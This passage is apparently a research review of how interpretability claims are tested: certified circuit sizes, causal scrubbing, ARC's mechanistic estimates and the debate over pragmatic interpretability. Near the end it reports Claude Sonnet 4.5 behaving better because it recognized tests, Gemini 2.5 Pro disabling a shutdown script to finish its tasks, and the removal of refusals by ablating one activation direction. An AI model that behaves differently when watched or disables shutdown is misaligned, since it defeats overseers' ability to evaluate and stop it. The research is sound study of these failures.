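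The number of trials needed also rises steeply as the true success rate approaches the threshold. The table covers the claim that some group of at most three hidden units carries a network's answer in more than 90% of swaps. The trial counts in the last column come from simulations with known success rates.

| Success rate of the best group | Theoretical minimum | Median trials needed |
|---|---|---|
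| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.5% | 21,200 | 83,700 |

No fixed number of trials is enough for every claim, because halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. A few hundred trials can establish that a rate is above 90% if it is really 99%, but not if it is 90.5%.

### Certifying the size of a circuit

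He et al. define circuit size as the number of parts in the smallest set on which interchange interventions succeed at a rate above a chosen threshold.

Researchers did not need to sample when they tested 30 recurrent networks that track whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Each network has only six hidden units, and so 64 possible sets of units. They tested every set in all 512 combinations of starting sequences and continuation, with a threshold of 90%. The circuits ranged from two to four units.

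The researchers then compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random training seed. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate on the indirect object task. The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last word, using source and base prompts that differed only in which name they repeated. Passing the 90% threshold took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models.

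These numbers are much smaller than the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit because they measure only how many heads are enough to switch the answer. Many others can take part in producing it. Circuit size can also jump when the network has hardly changed. Late in the training of one model, the success rate of its best pair of heads fell from 95.8% to 93.7% and later rose to 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the circuit size therefore went from two heads to three and back, while the model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

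When researchers search for the best set, the winner may have passed by luck. He and colleagues tested a procedure that tries every candidate on the same prompts and accepts the claim if any of them passes. Even when the best candidate's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their method, which accounts for the number of candidates, accepted no such claims in 3,600 trials on the language models.

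They also ran the method on seven larger language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks involved indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated the success rates on separate prompts. They then recorded the exact claims, and how much testing they expected each claim to need, before starting the final tests on newly drawn prompts.

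Of the 223 claims tested, 220 were certified, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims. The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. The best sets in those cases succeeded about 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, just above the threshold. At those rates, the theoretical minimum for certification is roughly 115,000 to 730,000 interventions, and the limit was 200,000, so the failures are not evidence that the claims were false.

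The 5% error limit applies to each claim separately, so 220 true-or-false decisions could produce about 11 mistakes on average if every claim were false by a very small margin. The researchers therefore checked every certified set on another sample, and each one passed its threshold again.

Showing that a small circuit exists takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller one does, because the first claim needs only one successful set, while the second requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model. With both kinds of evidence, the researchers established how many heads three Qwen models need to recall capital cities, a task all three perform almost perfectly. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, and the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters need exactly three.

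### A certified score and the name of an algorithm

These certificates cover a success rate or a circuit size for stated prompts, interventions and thresholds, but they don't establish that a researcher has named the algorithm correctly. In GPT-2 small, the three heads that He and colleagues found are S-inhibition heads, whereas the three that Asiaee tested are name movers. Both results can be right, because the experiments changed the model in different ways. Neither result shows what information the heads carry, and these swaps can't distinguish between accounts that predict the same results for them.

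A certificate can make a bad test look rigorous. The most flexible alignment maps scored 100% even in untrained language models, so 62 successful swaps using those maps would certify a score above 90% for an algorithm that the models don't implement.

Asiaee distinguishes estimation, which measures how large a score is, from identification, which establishes whether the score would reveal the structure we care about. More trials make the estimate more precise, but identification depends on the design of the experiment. Exhaustive testing removes sampling error but does not solve the identification problem, and neither do guarantees over continuous regions of inputs.

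Work on refusals by He and colleagues shows how much the wording of a certified claim matters. They tested whether a model answers more than 90% of harmful requests after a single direction is removed from its activations. They certified this with 120 to 200 trials each for five models that normally refuse 65% to 91% of such requests. Removing the direction cut those models' refusals to at most 1.4%. They could also certify the claim for the smallest model after 120 trials, but that model normally refuses only 6% of harmful requests, so the claim would be true even if removing the direction did nothing.

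## How much of a network an explanation must cover

Researchers disagree about what to do with the part of a network that an explanation leaves out, and a certified score does not resolve the disagreement. Some think an explanation is unfinished until it accounts for the remainder. Those who write compact proofs accept a remainder if they can bound the error it could cause, but small errors compound and soon make the bounds useless. Others ignore the remainder once the explanation helps with a practical task.

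### Loss recovered

Researchers usually measure the part of a network that an explanation leaves out by removing it and seeing how much worse the network performs. Causal scrubbing reports this as "loss recovered", where 0% is the loss with shuffled answers and 100% is the loss of the original network.

Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions, half of each kind, and always gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. Its loss is −log(0.95), or about 0.05. Shuffling gives half the questions the wrong answer, which raises the average loss to 1.52. If scrubbing raises the loss to 0.35, the score is

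(1.52 − 0.35) / (1.52 − 0.05) = 80%.

A score of 80% doesn't mean that the explanation covers 80% of the network, or 80% of what it does. If scrubbing destroyed everything the network had learned, so that it gave yes and no a probability of 0.5 each time, the loss would be 0.69 and the score would still be 56%. The zero point is low because a shuffled network gives a high probability to the wrong answer half the time, which produces a higher loss than giving each answer 0.5. Redwood Research chose this zero point to explain why the network makes the predictions it does, and warns that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

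The average loss can also stay the same when the outputs change a lot. One reader of Redwood Research's appendix on the method imagined a network that has learned sin(x), tested on data where the right answer is always 0. If scrubbing changed the network's output to cos(x), the explanation would still recover 100% of the loss, because both curves are equally far from 0 on average. The reader suggested comparing the scrubbed and original outputs for each input.

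Redwood Research had considered requiring a match on every output but preferred the average loss, because matching every output would force researchers to explain noise. They would have to explain every output of a network with random weights, even though it does "nothing interesting". An author also replied that matching outputs would not guarantee a complete explanation. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a circuit that computes only the first sin(x) matches it perfectly.

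Average loss is enough to test an explanation of why a network does well overall. A claim that the network implements a particular algorithm must also match the network's individual outputs, including its mistakes, so comparing those outputs one by one is a better test of that claim.

### Treating the remainder as noise

Researchers can sometimes leave part of a network unexplained and still make a definite claim about it. Redwood Research considers a hidden unit that stores two variables at once, so that each interferes with reading the other. The explanation splits what later layers read into the wanted value and an error, and the test replaces the error with one from another input. If the loss hardly changes, the error was behaving like noise. The loss should rise if the network was correcting for the error elsewhere, in which case the explanation has to include the correction.

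This works only if breaking up unexplained patterns can never improve a network's score. Redwood Research gives a counterexample, a game in which a network is asked to guess one bit of a scrambled number. It can't unscramble numbers, so its guesses are right half the time. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses and averages 0.5. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the network outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. Its average over both kinds of round is 0.25.

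Under the false hypothesis that the network computes the right answer in hard rounds, causal scrubbing may replace a hard input with any input that has the same answer. Half the time, the replacement is an easy input on which the network happens to output that answer, so the scrubbed network scores 10 points. Its average rises from 0 to 5 in hard rounds and falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in easy rounds, so overall it scores about 2.6, ten times as much as the real network.

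Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis and rejecting the hypothesis if those details change the score a lot. In the game, the opponent would point out that the network never guesses in hard rounds. But nobody knows how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network into incompatible parts.

### Estimating performance from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which contributed most of the ideas behind that proposal, has a different standard for a complete explanation. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 ARC post that introduced a collection of tiny trained networks, defines an explanation as an estimate of the network's performance deduced from its structure. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. Running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes doesn't qualify, because that generalizes from examples.

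A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses among ten answers, we could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One test of a mechanistic estimate compares its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network is 95% accurate, running it on a thousand random inputs typically gives an estimate of its accuracy within about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate must do at least as well using no more computation than those thousand runs. ARC conjectures that this is always possible with suitable advice about the network's structure.

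The second, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence remains after the explanation. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise, so correctly guessing ten coin tosses in a row carries ten bits. The total is the surprise of any checks that the explanation relies on plus the surprise of the network's actual accuracy given the estimate. ARC calls the network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights. Training selects weights that work, so we should expect that much coincidence.

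A compact proof has to assume the worst about whatever it leaves out, while a mechanistic estimate can treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. This avoids the huge safety margins that proofs need, but the estimate comes without a guarantee.

### The ten-parameter network

ARC's smallest example is a network with two hidden units and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, one after the other, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

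Let Δ be the network's score for the second position minus its score for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₁ is smaller and negative when x₀ is smaller. ARC explains why it almost always is:

1. **Rescale the hidden units** so that their input weights are 1 and −1. This changes nothing about the network's outputs.
2. **Divide up the inputs.** Each hidden unit is either active or inactive, which splits the plane of possible pairs into six wedges that meet at the origin. The signs and rough sizes of the weights imply that in every wedge Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge.
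3. **Check the four easy wedges.** Here it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In one of them, for example, x₁ is greater than x₀ and both are positive, so Δ is negative if a₁ is greater than a₀.
4. **Check the two hard wedges.** These contain the line where x₀ = x₁, so the network is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. They agree to within about one part in 2,048.

The small mismatch tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the true one, so the network is wrong about pairs that fall between the two lines. The inputs come from a bell curve around zero, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The two wedges between the lines therefore contain about 1 in 13,000 pairs (1 in 2π × 2,048), very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match these few calculations.

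| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 bits |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is above or below 1 in size | 4 bits |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four easy wedges | 4 bits |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the two hard wedges | 22 bits |
| **Total** | **40 bits** |

The calculation predicts the accuracy almost exactly, so there is hardly any remaining surprise to add. ARC did not measure how much selection training did, but thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches it, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. Still, the analysis gave ARC enough understanding to write down ten weights, all 1 or −1, that solve the task perfectly.

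Checking every wedge would not count as understanding a deeper network. The number of wedges grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise of the checks would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store all the weights.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four hidden units and 32 weights, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy (a hand-built version reached 99.99%). ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every case separately. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller network.

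The third network has 16 hidden units and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC understands some of it well. Two hidden units keep track of the largest number so far. After each new number, one holds the previous maximum and the other holds how much the new number exceeds it. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, they hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0.

Three more units compute the maximum of the numbers so far with at most one left out, minus the latest number. These maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 4, the maximum is still 5 after leaving out the 3 or the 4, but leaving out the 5 gives 4, the second-largest.

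ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten of these maxima and is 99% accurate. This network shows that the method works, but it is poor evidence that the trained network uses the method throughout. The hand-built network has 22 hidden units instead of 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in it. The two networks' accuracies differ by 3.7 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 3.7% of inputs. Most of the other 11 trained units are more densely connected, and ARC has not worked out how the approximation errors in its account add up. The evidence supports variable claims for five units but not an algorithm claim for the network.

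ARC challenged researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Because one estimate could be right by luck, the method has to work on average over many altered copies of the network.

Two readers published partial analyses in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One described four of the units with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance in those units' activations, but only about 95% on some subsets of inputs. The reader had not examined ten of the other units.

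The second reader found that ablating almost any unit badly hurt accuracy, so the network has few parts that an explanation can safely ignore. In this reader's account, the network stores the answer's position as an angle along a spiral, with a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. When asked to estimate the network's accuracy from this account, the reader produced formulas for the network's final state, one for each pair of positions. These formulas use only the two largest numbers, but the reader had already found that the network makes no mistakes when the other eight are set to zero. The formulas therefore leave out whatever causes the network's 4.7% error rate. The challenge appears to still be open.

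### Estimates for other networks

An earlier attempt, Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), did better on a different trained network, a one-layer transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers. Its method follows the likely range of each quantity through the network and treats many of them as independent. It estimated the average probability of the right answer at 0.99992, when the true value was 0.99990. On copies with random noise added to the weights, which is a harder test, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu strongly suspected that the argument exceeded its surprise budget, so an accurate estimate may not amount to full understanding by ARC's definition.

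ARC has since made more progress on untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights by passing an approximate probability distribution through the layers. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, and this held over a wide range of amounts. Some versions reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Training can create patterns that these approximations miss, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks.

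In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. Submissions closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entry shows a weakness in judging explanations by comparison with sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports an error score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling's. The entry ran every network on the same carefully spread set of inputs, so it beat sampling without any insight into a particular network. The score alone would not exclude it as an explanation, but ARC's definition would, because the entry relies on running the network.

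Even a successful mechanistic estimate does not settle the uniqueness claim and may not be understandable to people. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

### The pragmatic standard

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering after slow progress. The team proposed judging all interpretability research by its success on practical tasks.

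Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model released in 2025. The model's measured rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, but largely because it recognized the tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about the model's internal workings.

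Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which, like crosscoders, represent a model's activations as a few active features. Researchers compared these autoencoders partly by loss recovered, but the team could not say what anyone could do with a score that was higher but still below 100%. They learned more by testing a concrete prediction that classifiers built on the features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team still found the features useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

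Success on a task can support a claim about the intervention itself, such as that subtracting this direction changes the model's behavior on these tests. It is weaker evidence for a variable claim, that the direction represents the model's belief that it is being tested. Several other directions stopped Claude from mentioning tests but did not bring out the bad behavior, so the label may be too simple. The result provides almost no evidence for an algorithm claim, because it does not explain the steps from recognizing a test to behaving well.

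Some practical tasks don't require looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish its math problems. Nanda's team read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that a clearer prompt would fix this, and when they tried one, the model always complied. This is good evidence about what caused the behavior, but it doesn't support any claim about the model's components or variables.

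The team does accept tests of understanding, including falsifiable predictions about what an intervention will do and attempts to uncover a goal that other researchers hid in a model. The pragmatic standard can therefore support stronger claims when researchers choose a task that separates rival explanations. Critics worry that they will choose other tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the work that survives will be whatever beat a simple baseline, "not whatever produced understanding".

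Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse networks, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that if we don't know why a fix works, we can't tell when it will stop working, especially on future models that differ from today's. But Gao concedes that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question perfectly requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer.

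### Predicting failures

Much of this dispute is about whether the unexplained part of a network matters on untested inputs. Researchers could test this by using a partial explanation to predict which new inputs the network will get wrong and recording those predictions. They could then compare them with predictions from simpler methods, such as using the network's own confidence or training a simple classifier on its past mistakes.

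The 432-parameter network would be a good first test, because it makes many mistakes and anyone can generate new inputs. A simple rule might predict an error whenever the second- and third-largest numbers are close together. An explanation that covers five of the 16 hidden units should predict which of those inputs the network gets wrong. If it predicts errors no better than the rule does, the other 11 units matter for predicting errors.

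The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers used the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse network to correctly predict an unexpected error, but they did not report comparing this approach with a method of finding errors that takes less effort. Wang and colleagues also predicted an error on the indirect object task, but someone could have guessed it without the circuit. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoders had no general advantage on unfamiliar data.

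Explanations should have their largest advantage when failures are too rare for low-compute methods to learn from. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each for about one in a million inputs. Estimating the output's probability by sampling takes roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs. Hilton (2025) reported in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers.

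Those experiments estimated how often an output occurs, which is easier than predicting which inputs cause it. If partial explanations can also predict those inputs, and do so better than simple methods given the same amount of compute, Nanda's team will have a strong case for ignoring the rest of the network on such tasks. ARC will have a practical as well as a theoretical reason to demand full coverage if only nearly complete explanations can do this.
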